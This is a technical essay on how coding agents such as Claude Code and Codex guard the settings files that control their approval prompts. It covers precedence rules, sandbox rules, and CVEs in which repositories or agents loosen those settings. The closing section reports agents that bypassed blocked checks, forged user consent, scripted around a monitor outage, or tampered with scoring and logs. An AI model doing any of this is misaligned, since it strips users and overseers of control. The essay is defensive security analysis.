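Claude Code and Codex each mainly protect their own settings. Claude Code's protected paths include `.claude` but not `.codex`. Codex protects `.codex` and `.agents`, but its default list doesn't include `.claude` or `.vscode`, so each product treats the other's settings as ordinary project files. *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* (Kaplan, 2026) found that both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings but would weaken each other's.

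Auditing each product separately would miss this. Let *W*₁ and *A*₁ be the first agent's sets, and *W*₂ and *A*₂ the second's. Both products can pass their own test, with *W*₁ ∩ *A*₁ and *W*₂ ∩ *A*₂ empty, while *W*₁ still overlaps with *A*₂.

The gap can also undo the first agent's protection of its own settings. The second agent takes its configuration from files the first can write, so whatever the second can write without approval belongs in the first agent's *W*\*. If that includes the first agent's settings, the first agent can loosen them through the second.

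With *n* agents, the condition has to hold for every pair:

*W*ᵢ\* ∩ *A*ⱼ = ∅ for all *i* and *j*.

That makes *n*² checks, of which the products' guards on their own settings cover at most *n*. The user is left with at least two checks for two agents and at least twenty for five. The simplest remedy is to combine the lists *A*₁ to *A*ₙ and apply the combined list to every agent. The combined list should include settings for agents that the user has installed but seldom opens, because a changed setting can take effect the next time the agent is launched.

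Vendors can't be expected to list every competitor's files, so whoever sets up the machine has to build the combined list. Some products let users extend the built-in protection. OpenAI's *Permissions*, for example, shows a Codex profile that keeps another tool's settings folder, `.devcontainer`, read-only inside a writable project.

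## Decide which settings files may grant autonomy

An inventory lists the values that can raise an agent's autonomy. The harness also needs a precedence rule, which determines whose value applies when the project's, user's and administrator's files set it differently. Claude Code and Codex both let a project's file override the user's, which works well for ordinary preferences but badly for approvals.

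### Why a project's file overrides the user's

In May 2026, Anthropic summed up the principle as "more specific scopes take precedence". A project file covers one project and a user file covers all of them, so the project file was probably written with better knowledge of what that project needs. If a team has picked a model for its code, a new member gets that model automatically and can still override it in a local file. A bad value for a setting like this does little harm. Anthropic's example of a conflict between files is a setting that shows tips while Claude Code works.

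Codex applies the same idea inside a project. OpenAI says Codex loads every `.codex/config.toml` between the project's root and the folder the user is working in, and the file closest to that folder takes precedence. In a large repository, whoever maintains a subfolder can therefore override the root's settings for anyone who starts Codex there.

Approval settings are different because the user bears the risk of a permissive value, and a project's settings file has more possible authors than any other settings file. A stranger may have written it before the user started working on the project. Any colleague with commit rights can change it, and so can an agent if the file is in its write scope. An author isn't entitled to consent on the user's behalf just because the file is specific to one project.

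In Anthropic's example from May, the project's settings deny an action that the user's settings allow. The project's settings take precedence, which is harmless because the agent becomes stricter. In the opposite case, the same principle would let a downloaded file cancel an approval prompt that the user had asked for.

### The tighten-only rule

The alternative is to let a project file tighten approvals but never loosen them. Let F_M, F_U and F_P be the sets of actions that the managed, user and project settings would each let run without asking. Under the tighten-only rule, the agent may run unasked only what all three permit:

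F = F_M ∩ F_U ∩ F_P.

This set can't be larger than F_M ∩ F_U, so the project file can't give the agent any freedom that the user and the administrator haven't both granted. This is true no matter who wrote the file, so the harness doesn't need to check.

An imaginary harness stores one of three values for each action: run it, ask first, or block it. A developer at a company clones a repository, and the three settings files contain conflicting values.

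| Action | Managed | User | Project | Most specific wins | Tighten-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit source files | Run | Run | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Run the tests | Run | Ask | Run | Run | Ask |
| Push to the shared repository | Block | Ask | Run | Run | Block |

The rules give the same result for editing because the project's value is already the strictest. They give different results for the tests, where the developer wanted a prompt and the project's file removes it, and for pushing, where the project's file overrides a company ban.

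Claude Code would avoid that last result because it ranks managed settings above all others. If the imaginary harness did the same, it would block the push, but it would still run the tests without asking. It would also now edit source files without asking, because the company's "run" would outrank the project's "ask". Reordering the files only changes which of them can loosen the others. To prevent any loosening, the harness has to compare the values and use the strictest.

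### What the rule has to specify

A missing rule needs a different meaning in each file. If the project file has no rule for an action, it adds no restriction. If the user's file has none, the harness must apply the product's default, which is usually to ask. Otherwise, a project file that allows the action would let the agent proceed without asking, just because the user hadn't written a rule.

Claude Code combines the permission rules from all settings files and checks ask rules before allow rules. A user's ask rule therefore overrides a project's allow rule for the same command, as the tighten-only rule requires. But many prompts come from the default mode, not from an ask rule, and a project's allow rule removes those prompts without conflicting with anything the user wrote.

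The harness also has to compare the combined effect of the settings, because a single value can be misleading. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* for Codex lists separate keys for the approval policy and the sandbox. An approval policy of `never` is much more dangerous when the sandbox is set to `danger-full-access` than when it is `read-only`. A harness that checked one key at a time could also accept a change that turns on a sandbox because it looks stricter, even where that change removes approval prompts.

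A simpler design lets project files set only keys that can't loosen restrictions. Claude Code's `disableAutoMode` is one such key. According to Anthropic, any settings file can use it to turn off auto mode. A few security keys also qualify because their stricter value always applies, including the one that disables connectors from the user's claude.ai account.

The main drawback of the tighten-only rule is that it makes sharing permissions within a team less convenient. Anthropic recommends committing the shared settings file so that everyone who clones the repository gets the same permissions, and a shared allow rule for `npm test` saves each member a prompt. Under the tighten-only rule, that allow rule would have no effect until the user accepted it. A harness could show the user the project's proposed rules once and save the accepted ones in the user's own settings. This would keep most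 of the convenience while ensuring that the user grants the permissions.

A hostile project could also use the rule to require a prompt for every action. This would annoy users, and those who face too many prompts may stop reading them, but a project that removes the prompts is more dangerous.

### CVE-2026-33068

A tighten-only rule doesn't help if the harness acts on a project's settings file before checking whether the user trusts the project. Claude Code versions before 2.1.53 had this flaw, which the US National Vulnerability Database describes in *CVE-2026-33068 Detail* (2026).

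Claude Code was supposed to ask users whether they trusted a folder when they first opened it. But before deciding whether to show that dialog, it determined the permission mode from the settings files, including the repository's own `.claude/settings.json`. If the repository's file set the mode to `bypassPermissions`, Claude Code silently skipped the dialog. The user could then be working in a stranger's repository with almost no prompts, without having agreed to trust the repository or use that mode.

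GitHub rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high severity. An attacker needs no account on the victim's machine, but the victim has to open the repository. GitHub filed the flaw under "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", which describes the cause much better than the command-injection label on the Copilot flaw.

OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, contains the advisory, published on March 19, 2026. It credits cantina_xyz, who reported the flaw through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Users with automatic updates already had the fix by that date, while others had to install it themselves.

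Claude Code has to know the mode before a session starts, so reading the settings early was reasonable in itself. The mistake was to include the project's file at that point. A safe startup follows this order:

1. Read the managed settings, the user settings and the user's record of trusted folders, all of which must lie outside the project.
2. If the record doesn't include this folder, ask the user.
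3. Read the project's settings only if the user trusts the folder.
4. Work out the mode, and let the project's settings make it stricter but not looser.

Claude Code keeps its trust decisions in `~/.claude.json`, in the user's home folder, where a cloned repository can't supply them. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex skips the configuration, hooks and rules of a project that the user has marked as untrusted, but still loads the user's own.

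The order has to cover everything a harness does with a folder at startup, including features that don't seem to involve settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a comparable flaw in the command-line agent of Cursor, an AI code editor. Manifold Security found the flaw in a feature for isolated working copies and reported it on July 20, 2026. Cursor fixed it within three days, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

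In September 2026, Manifold Security reported that several coding agents could apply settings from a repository's own Git configuration when they opened the folder, before the user had trusted it. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, points out that VS Code fixed this kind of flaw in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder, whereas Claude Code's fix removes individual Git settings and has to be repeated wherever a new feature calls Git.

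### What Claude Code accepts from a project

The fix in version 2.1.53 dealt with the skipped dialog, but a project's file could still choose the mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file until version 2.1.257. A trusted repository could therefore still start sessions with almost no prompts, even if somebody added the value after the user had granted trust. Version 2.1.257 was out by September 4, 2026, when paddo was running 2.1.259.

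Claude Code now ignores the values `auto` and `bypassPermissions` in both the shared and the local project file, but accepts the others. The table shows the effect for someone who starts Claude Code in a terminal and whose own settings specify Manual mode, which requires approval for most actions.

| Mode in the project's file | Mode the session starts in | Looser than the user's choice? |
|---|---|---|
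| `bypassPermissions` | Manual | No |
| `auto` | The built-in default, which is usually auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans | Yes, on those plans |
| `acceptEdits` | `acceptEdits` | Yes, for file edits and common file commands in the working folder |
| `plan` | `plan` | Partly: it blocks edits, but the reviewing model may approve commands |
| `dontAsk` | `dontAsk` | No, it refuses whatever Manual would ask about |

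When Claude Code ignores `auto` in a project file, it uses the built-in default rather than the mode in the user's own file, according to Anthropic's documentation. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, that default is normally auto mode. Taken literally, this means a repository can still replace a user's choice of Manual with auto mode by including a value that Claude Code ignores.

Users who want Manual mode everywhere have two documented ways to avoid this. They can start each session with `--permission-mode default`, since a flag takes priority over the files, or set `disableAutoMode` in their user settings and give up auto mode entirely. A better fix would be for Claude Code to treat an ignored value as missing and use the next file's value.

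Claude Code's VS Code extension avoids the problem because it never reads the project's settings files to choose the starting mode. Cloud sessions are also stricter than the terminal, since they ignore `bypassPermissions` and `dontAsk` from settings files, but they still accept `acceptEdits`.

A project can still loosen approvals through allow rules. Rules in the shared project file take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Rules in the local file take effect without that step if Git doesn't track the file, because Anthropic regards an untracked local file as the user's own. If the repository does track it, the trust requirement applies, so an author can't avoid the dialog by committing allow rules in the local file. However, a build script or another program could have created an untracked file, so its location is only weak evidence that the user wrote it.

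### What VS Code and Codex accept

VS Code's newer Copilot harness doesn't copy approvals from workspace settings. Microsoft adds that sessions on a remote machine keep their own approvals, so a grant made on the user's computer doesn't apply there. Leaving out workspace approvals is simpler than a tighten-only rule because the harness has no values to compare. But a team then can't use the workspace's approval settings to require a prompt before a risky command.

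In VS Code, a user's rule that requires a prompt for a command overrides one that approves it. But the Copilot harness can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks those rules, so the user may see no prompt even for a command they set to require one.

Accounts of Codex differ on whether a project's file can set the approval policy. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security company Mindgard, lists `approval_policy` and `sandbox_mode` among the settings a project can influence, while some other guides list both among the keys Codex ignores in project files. OpenAI's documentation supports Mindgard's account. Its list of nine keys that Codex ignores there, such as those for model providers, notification commands and telemetry, includes neither setting. It also says that a trusted project's file takes precedence over the user's.

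A trusted project can therefore loosen Codex's approvals, unless an administrator has forbidden the looser setting. This seems intentional, since OpenAI's *Codex Manual* recommends keeping approvals and sandboxing tight by default and loosening them "only for trusted repos or specific workflows". It also recommends putting repository-specific behavior in the project's settings file.

OpenAI made Codex ignore the nine keys because they could redirect credentials, change how Codex logs in to a model provider, or run notification and telemetry commands on the user's machine. The approval policy and sandbox settings can lead to the same harm. A project that sets the policy to `never` and turns off the sandbox lets the agent run a command that reads credentials and sends them elsewhere. OpenAI could prevent this by adding these two keys to the ignored list, or by accepting them from a project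 only when they are stricter than the user's values.

### Whether trust in a folder should last

In Codex, and to a lesser extent in Claude Code, a project's ability to loosen approvals depends on whether the user has trusted its folder. Users normally grant that trust once, but the project's files keep changing. In February 2026, Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents would load changed configuration from a trusted folder without asking again. All three companies closed the reports without treating the behavior as a vulnerability.

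According to Mindgard, Anthropic holds that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they change, and that pull requests and code review are the check on those changes. OpenAI's reviewer replied that the user had already trusted the repository and that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, in which people click through without reading. The reviewer also worried that several developer tools might each ask about the same change. Google classified the behavior of its Gemini CLI as intended. Gemini CLI shows a project's MCP servers in its first trust dialog but loads later changes to them without showing another dialog.

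Mindgard answers that the dialog doesn't tell users they are approving all future changes. Trust granted in January also covers changes made by anyone who steals a colleague's access token in March, or by a contractor who joins in July. Mindgard doubts that code review will catch a one-word change to a configuration file in a forty-file pull request, especially if the reviewer doesn't know that the word determines which program starts.

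Code review also may not stop an agent from changing its own settings. Reviewers check changes before they enter the shared repository, but the agent edits the copy on the user's machine. A changed setting there can take effect in the next session, before anyone has opened a pull request. The local settings file normally stays out of Git, so reviewers don't see it.

Mindgard proposes storing a hash of the configuration files and of every script they refer to, then showing the user what changed and who changed it. It argues that approval fatigue would be limited because these settings rarely change once a project is running, so most users would go a typical week without a prompt. Mindgard gives no measurements, and the number of prompts would depend on how much the check covers. Including the scripts closes the gap that Joshi noted, but it would also produce more prompts because scripts change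 more often than configuration.

Some products already ask for approval again after certain changes, as VS Code does when an MCP server's configuration changes. Cursor used to tie its approval to an MCP server's name, which let somebody change the command behind an approved name (CVE-2025-54136). Mindgard reports that Cursor released a fix thirteen days after the disclosure.

Codex's review of new and changed hooks relies on a hash of each hook's definition, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks from untrusted projects, version 0.129.0 added the hash, and version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. So OpenAI accepts the extra prompts for hooks, even though its reviewer objected to them for project configuration in general. An MCP server entry also starts a program, so it is hard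 to see why it should get less protection.

The critics are more convincing about settings that start programs or reduce approvals, because there are few of them and a single bad change can be serious. The vendors' concern about fatigue is stronger for the rest of a project's files, which change constantly. A tighten-only rule would also narrow the dispute, because no change to a project's settings file could loosen approvals. The harness would then need to ask again mainly about settings that start programs.

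Until products work this way, users have to assume that trusting a folder also covers later changes to its configuration. Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a folder like running the project's setup script, and opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

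## Block writes to the settings

A precedence rule can stop a project's settings file from loosening approvals, but some file must still be able to loosen them. For most people, that is the settings file in their own account, which is safe only if the agent can't write to it.

In July 2025, Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp stored its allow rules and MCP server entries in the user's own VS Code settings, where a downloaded repository couldn't supply them. But Amp could also write files outside the project folder without asking. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, the agent could therefore add an allow rule for itself, or an MCP server that Amp would start immediately. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within a few days of the report.

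Embrace The Red notes that the user's folder is usually a good place for settings, because most agents can write only inside the project. An auditor who checked only where Amp kept its settings would have approved the design. Moving a value out of the project removes it from the overlap between *W* and *A* only if the new location is also outside *W*.

Designers can block an agent's writes to its approval settings with a confirmation in the edit tool, a read-only rule in the sandbox, or a settings file that belongs to another account. These methods act at different points, so they stop different writes.

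### What each layer stops

The last column of the table assumes that the process making the write runs under an account that isn't allowed to change the file.

| Attempted write to a settings file | Confirmation in the edit tool | Read-only rule in the sandbox | File owned by another account |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the agent's edit tool | Holds it until a person approves | Stops it if the edit tool obeys the sandbox's rules | Stops it |
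| By a script that the agent edits and runs | Doesn't stop it | Stops it while the script runs in the sandbox | Stops it |
| By an MCP server or a hook | Doesn't stop it | Usually doesn't stop it | Stops it |
| By the edit tool in an auto-approve mode | Often doesn't stop it | Stops it unless the mode also turns off the sandbox | Stops it |

### Confirmation in the edit tool

For the confirmation that VS Code added in version 1.104, the harness compares the path in each edit request with a list of sensitive files and waits for the user if it finds a match. This check is easy to build, works on every operating system, and lets the user approve the edit.

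Comparing each request's target with the settings file doesn't cover shell commands. If an agent puts code that changes the settings in a test script and then runs `npm test`, neither request targets the settings file, so the check finds no match. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which its AI Red Team published in January 2026, explains that once a separate process is running, the application that started it can't see or control what it does.

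Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* acknowledges in its table of controls that sensitive-edit approval is no "guarantee against changes from commands and other tools" and that auto-approval modes can bypass it. The user may also miss such a change afterwards, because VS Code's list of files to review leaves out some of the changes that commands, scripts and external tools make. Microsoft therefore tells users to inspect changed and untracked files before they integrate the agent's work.

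A harness can narrow the gap by checking commands before it runs them. In `acceptEdits` mode, Claude Code runs common file commands such as `sed`, `mv` and `cp` inside the working folder without a prompt, but asks for approval when the target is a protected path. This check catches commands that show the path in their text, but it can't catch a write that happens inside a program.

The order of a harness's list also matters. CoCo, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, asks before edits to JSON files in `.vscode`, anything in `.git`, and project files such as `package.json`. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, users can add their own patterns, and the last matching pattern wins. A broad auto-approve pattern at the end of the list would cancel every protection above it. It would be safer if a pattern that requires a prompt always won, as an ask rule does in Claude Code when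 an allow rule matches the same command.

### A read-only rule in the sandbox

A sandbox checks the agent's writes instead of its requests. On Linux, Codex builds its sandbox with bubblewrap, a program that gives a process its own view of the file system. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex first makes everything read-only, then makes the folders where the agent may work writable, and finally makes the protected paths inside those folders read-only again. If the altered test script tries to change a file in `.codex`, the operating system blocks the write, whatever command started the script.

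Programs that the agent's commands start, such as Git, package managers and test runners, inherit the same limits. In OpenAI's Codex, unlike in Claude Code, the sandbox also applies to built-in file operations, so one rule covers both those operations and the agent's commands.

A sandbox rule is only useful if the platform can enforce it. According to OpenAI, Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the system's sandbox can't apply the chosen policy, and on Linux and Windows it refuses some policies for the same reason. A protection on settings should fail this way. If the command ran without the policy, a user who saw it succeed would assume that the protection was working.

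Processes outside the sandbox are the main weakness. OpenAI says that MCP servers, app connectors and approved requests to leave the sandbox have their own controls, and Microsoft warns that its sandbox covers "supported processes, not every tool". Saved approvals can also weaken the protection. When a command matches an allow rule, Codex runs it outside the sandbox, so a user who allows `npm test` also removes the read-only rule from everything the tests do. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, approving a command doesn't expand what it can reach inside the sandbox. Someone who uses both products could easily assume that approval works the same way in each.

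### A settings file that belongs to another account

Ordinary file permissions can protect the settings when the agent's commands run under a different account from the one that owns the settings. An administrator's account can own the settings while the agent runs under the user's account, or the user's account can own them while the agent's commands run under an account with fewer rights.

OpenAI uses the second arrangement in the stronger of its two Windows sandboxes, which can run commands as dedicated users with low privileges. The harness can stay in the user's account, so it can still save a new allow rule when the user accepts one. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole editor, along with the hooks, MCP start-up scripts and tools it launches, and running these as their own user where possible. This also blocks writes through MCP servers, which most sandboxes allow.

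On Linux and macOS, another account must own the settings file and control the folder it is in, as well as the folders above, because anyone who can write to a folder can normally delete a file in it and create a new one with the same name. This works well for user settings and managed settings but badly for project settings, because an agent needs to create and rename files in the project folder to do its work. The protection also fails if the agent's account can gain administrator rights without a password, which is common on developers' machines and in containers.

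For one developer on one machine, the sandbox rule gives the most protection for the effort. Adding the edit-tool confirmation covers tools that run outside the sandbox. A separate account is worth the extra setup when agents run unattended or use many third-party MCP servers.

### Protect a file before it exists

Before version 2.1.2, Claude Code's Linux sandbox made `.claude/settings.local.json` read-only but did not protect the shared settings file next to it, `settings.json`, if that file was missing when Claude Code started. The folder itself was writable. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and put a start-of-session hook in it. The next time the user started Claude Code, the hook would run outside the sandbox with the user's permissions.

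The shared settings file is usually missing, because it exists only in projects where somebody has chosen to create one. Developers with no special configuration therefore had the least protection. An auditor who tested the sandbox in a project that had the file would have seen the write fail and concluded that the rule worked.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) credits HackerOne user edbr with reporting the flaw. Anthropic had sent the fix to users with automatic updates before the flaw became public on February 6, 2026. Everyone else had to install version 2.1.2 or later themselves.

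VS Code's edit tool had the same flaw three months earlier. In versions of the Copilot Chat extension before 0.32.5, an agent misled by prompt injection could bypass the confirmation for sensitive files. GitHub's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025) describes a fix that guards new files in much the same way as changes to existing ones. It also names `.vscode/settings.json` as a file the guard is meant to cover, which the release notes for version 1.104 had left unclear.

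Codex also had this gap. It protected an existing `.codex` folder at the top of a project, but if the folder didn't exist, the agent could create it and write a `config.toml` there without the approval that a later edit would have needed. OpenAI closed the gap on macOS and Linux on March 26, 2026. On macOS, the sandbox now denies writes to the folder's path as well as to anything below it, so the agent can't create the folder. On Linux, Codex mounts the system's empty device, `/dev/null`, at the first missing part of the path, so the agent can't create the folder there either.

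OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still gave the old rule in June 2026, after the code had changed. In the current Codex code, a missing `.codex` folder at the top of the project has the same protection as an existing one, unless the user has written an explicit rule for that path.

OpenAI limited the March change to the top-level folder and to the macOS and Linux sandboxes, so it doesn't establish what happens on native Windows. It also doesn't mention `.agents`, another folder that Codex protects. The June documentation describes that folder, too, as read-only only when it exists. Anyone who relies on either protection should test it in an empty project.

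Designers should protect the path of a settings file or folder even if nothing exists there yet. Making a whole configuration folder read-only is more reliable than listing the files inside it, because a list needs a new entry whenever the product starts reading another file. If the folder may be missing, the rule has to stop the agent from creating it.

### Compare the real path

Both the edit-tool confirmation and the sandbox rule depend on recognizing the file, but a file can have many paths. A path can go up a folder and back down, use different capital letters on a system that ignores case, or pass through a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location. A harness that compares the text of a path with its list of protected paths can therefore approve a write to a file it is meant to guard.

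A safer check takes these steps:

1. Turn the requested path into a full path from the root of the disk, and remove any steps up and down.
2. Follow every link along the way. If the file doesn't exist yet, do this for the nearest parent folder that does.
3. Apply the file system's own rules on capital letters and alternative names.
4. Compare the result with a list of protected paths that has gone through the same steps.
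5. Show the user the resolved path, and write to exactly that file without looking up the original name again.

The last step matters because another process could change a link after the check and before the write.

Microsoft had to fix a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-62449, soon after adding the confirmation to VS Code. Microsoft classifies it as path traversal, meaning that the program failed to confine a path to its intended folder. An attacker could use it to bypass VS Code's protection for sensitive files. The fix came in Copilot Chat 0.32.5, which also closed the gap for new files. GitHub's advisory GHSA-pv7g-9595-vx6g probably describes the same flaw.

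In June 2026 Microsoft published another path traversal flaw in Copilot and VS Code, CVE-2026-45482. Stack.watch's *Microsoft Visual Studio Code CoPilot Chat Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) lists it as letting an attacker bypass a security feature but doesn't identify the feature, so it may not be the settings guard. Still, two such flaws within about seven months are a reason not to rely on path comparison alone.

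### GhostApproval

In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants mishandled links in a similar way. *GhostApproval* describes agents that followed a link in a project and wrote to a sensitive file elsewhere on the machine, while the user saw at most the link's harmless name. In one test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the real target as a Claude settings file, but the approval prompt showed only the link's name.

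| Product | Vendor's response | Position at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Amazon Web Services accepted the report and assigned CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed on May 27, in language server 1.69.0 |
| Google Antigravity | Google accepted the report | Fixed on May 22 |
| Cursor | Cursor accepted the report and published CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Augment | Augment acknowledged the report in February | No fix released |
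| Windsurf | Its maker, Cognition, acknowledged the report in June | No fix released |
| Claude Code | Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model | Resolves links and warns the user |

Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, advised Augment and Windsurf users on July 9 to watch for updates.

Amazon Q and Windsurf also wrote the change to disk before the user could respond, so their buttons could only undo it, like Copilot's "keep" button in 2025. Undo protects settings particularly poorly, because a harness may load the new value before anyone clicks. Wiz recommends resolving links before showing a prompt, warning clearly when the real target is outside the project, and never writing before the user has approved.

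Anthropic argued that the user had made the decision by trusting the folder and then approving the edit. Wiz replied, correctly, that consent requires accurate information. A confirmation that shows the wrong file name doesn't protect a settings file, because the user has only agreed to change the file named. The user's trust in the folder doesn't support Anthropic's argument much either, because the file at risk may be outside that folder.

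The disagreement now matters less in practice because Claude Code shows the warning. Anthropic told Wiz it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, on February 5, nine days before Wiz reported the flaw. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and confirms the warning only for version 2.1.173 and later. The early warning may have missed the case Wiz tested, so version 2.1.173 is the safer minimum.

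Sandboxes also have to handle links. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex began in April 2026 to apply the read-only rule to a link's target when a protected path is a link. In some working copies, `.git` is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, and Codex makes both the file and the folder read-only.

### What Claude Code and Codex protect

Claude Code's protected paths include its own settings, editor settings, shell start-up files, Git's folders, and the configuration of package managers and build tools such as npm, Yarn, Bazel and Gradle. Many of these files can make another program run code later. Everything inside `.claude` is protected except a folder where Claude Code keeps separate working copies of a project.

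Anthropic sets out what happens to a write to one of these paths in each mode.

| Mode | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Manual and `acceptEdits` | Asks the user |
| `plan` | Asks the classifier, or the user if auto mode isn't available; allows the write if the session can switch to `bypassPermissions` |
| `auto` | Asks the classifier |
| `dontAsk` | Refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | Allows the write |

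The row for `plan` mode may surprise people who use that mode to look at a project before changing anything. If they started the session with `bypassPermissions` available, Claude Code still tells the model not to edit files but no longer enforces this. In sessions started with the `--restricted` flag, by contrast, the classifier can't approve writes to protected paths.

An allow rule in a settings file doesn't remove the protection, because Claude Code checks for protected paths before it reads those rules. The outcomes in the table stay the same even if a user or repository adds a rule that allows all edits in `.claude`. This is an advantage over VS Code and CoCo, where the list of exceptions is an ordinary setting.

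Codex has a much shorter list. It covers only `.codex`, `.agents`, `.git` and the Git folder that a `.git` file points to, with everything inside them. Shell start-up files aren't on the list, but they are usually in the home folder, outside the area where Codex may write by default.

The Codex list depends on the sandbox, not on the approval policy. A user who sets the policy to `never` but keeps the ordinary `workspace-write` sandbox gets no prompts, and the agent still can't write to `.codex`. Choosing `danger-full-access` removes both the sandbox and the protection. In Claude Code, the mode that turns off the prompts also turns off the check on protected paths. Deny rules still apply in that mode, so a user who needs the mode can add deny rules for the settings files and run scripts in a sandbox.

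### When the user wants the agent to edit these files

Developers often have good reasons to ask an agent to change its own configuration. Writing a hook, adding an MCP server or correcting a build task is fiddly work that a coding agent does well. Many of the protected files also hold ordinary preferences. For example, a `.vscode/settings.json` file may contain both the project's formatting rules and an approval setting. A harness that guards whole files has to apply the same rule to both.

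NVIDIA's Red Team takes the strictest position. One of its three mandatory controls is to block writes to configuration files, wherever they are, and it says the editor shouldn't let users approve exceptions. Only a direct, manual edit by the user is acceptable. Embrace The Red asks only that an agent not change critical files without the developer's explicit consent. Claude Code's prompts and VS Code's confirmation meet Embrace The Red's standard when they work, but they don't meet NVIDIA's.

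The argument for the stricter rule is that carelessly approving one edit to a settings file may allow every later action. NVIDIA also warns of approval fatigue and opposes saving approvals for potentially dangerous actions. Claude Code's option to let the agent edit its own settings for the rest of the session is such a saved approval. A user who chooses it to fix one hook also lets the agent add allow rules later in the session.

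A complete block can leave users worse off than a prompt would, because a user who can't get an agent to fix a build file may switch to a mode that skips all checks. None of these sources measures how often that happens.

The agent and the user can avoid most of this conflict if the agent proposes a change and the user applies it. The agent writes the change as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, and saves it in an ordinary folder or shows it in the chat. The user reads the patch and applies it from their own terminal or editor, so the agent never needs permission to write to the settings file. OpenAI recommends patches, through `git diff` and `git apply`, for version-controlled files in general, mainly because they make changes easy to review and undo.

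Applying a patch differs from answering an approval prompt in two ways. It takes a deliberate step outside the agent's session, which is harder to do by reflex than pressing a key. The permission also covers only that one change, because the user's own program makes the write.

The method needs some care to be safe:

- The agent must not be able to apply the patch itself, so the sandbox or the file's ownership still has to block the write.
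- The user must apply the version they read. If the patch is in a folder where the agent can write, the agent could change it in the meantime, so the user should copy it first or stop the agent.
- The patch should contain only the settings change, so that other edits can't hide it.
- A good harness would also explain the effect in words, for example that `npm test` will now run without a prompt. It should work this out from the change itself and not use the model's description, which an attacker's text could have influenced.

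A careless user can still apply a harmful patch, so this method suits rare, serious changes better than daily ones. Files that control approvals or start programs outside the sandbox, such as hooks and MCP server entries, change rarely enough to block all agent writes and have the user apply patches. For files that developers change often, such as `package.json`, a prompt that shows the real path and the full change is a reasonable compromise. Vendors could help by keeping approval settings in separate files, so that blocking writes to them doesn't also block changes to harmless settings such as indentation.

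## Keep changes of mode in human hands

Protecting the settings files doesn't cover every way to loosen an agent's approvals. A user can change the mode of a running session with a key press or a click, and can save a new allow rule by answering a prompt. These changes are safe only if a person makes them. The agent must not be able to operate the controls itself, or start another session in which the approvals are already loose.

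### Evidence that agents loosen their own limits

Anthropic monitors its models' behavior inside the company, in both ordinary work and evaluations. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model got around a restriction to finish some version of its user's task in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. A completion is normally a single reply, so in sessions of 200 replies, a rate of 0.01 percent could affect as many as one session in 50.

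Some of these cases were workarounds for a single blocked action. In one, a faulty security check blocked every version-control command, and the agent tried to bypass it. In another, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the agent supplied a quotation the user had never written. A harness can prevent such forgery by accepting consent only from the user's own input.

Other cases would also have weakened oversight of later actions. During an outage of the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, a near-final version of the model wrote and saved a script for running commands in future outages. In fewer than 0.001 percent of completions, the model prepared to launch other agents in `bypassPermissions` mode, although it was running in auto mode. Auto mode blocked the one launch that Anthropic describes in detail.

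Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete its user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. But a saved script or an unsupervised second agent can outlast the task, so designers should judge creating either one by its effect on later approvals, whatever the reason. Anthropic's monitoring also found no long-term strategy for evading oversight, but this is only partly reassuring because the same model was among the best Anthropic has tested at completing a hidden side task undetected.

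The evidence from OpenAI is less specific. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. Circumventing restrictions was among the most common problems, though it affected less than 1 percent of traffic. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies may define and count such behavior differently.

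OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the new model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't prove a model is reliable, partly because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

The clearest case of deliberate interference with oversight occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark that accidentally included impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, though they should have been isolated. Many tried to tamper with the scoring or the logs of their own actions, and this effort led to an attack on the company Hugging Face. Agents had altered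 small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

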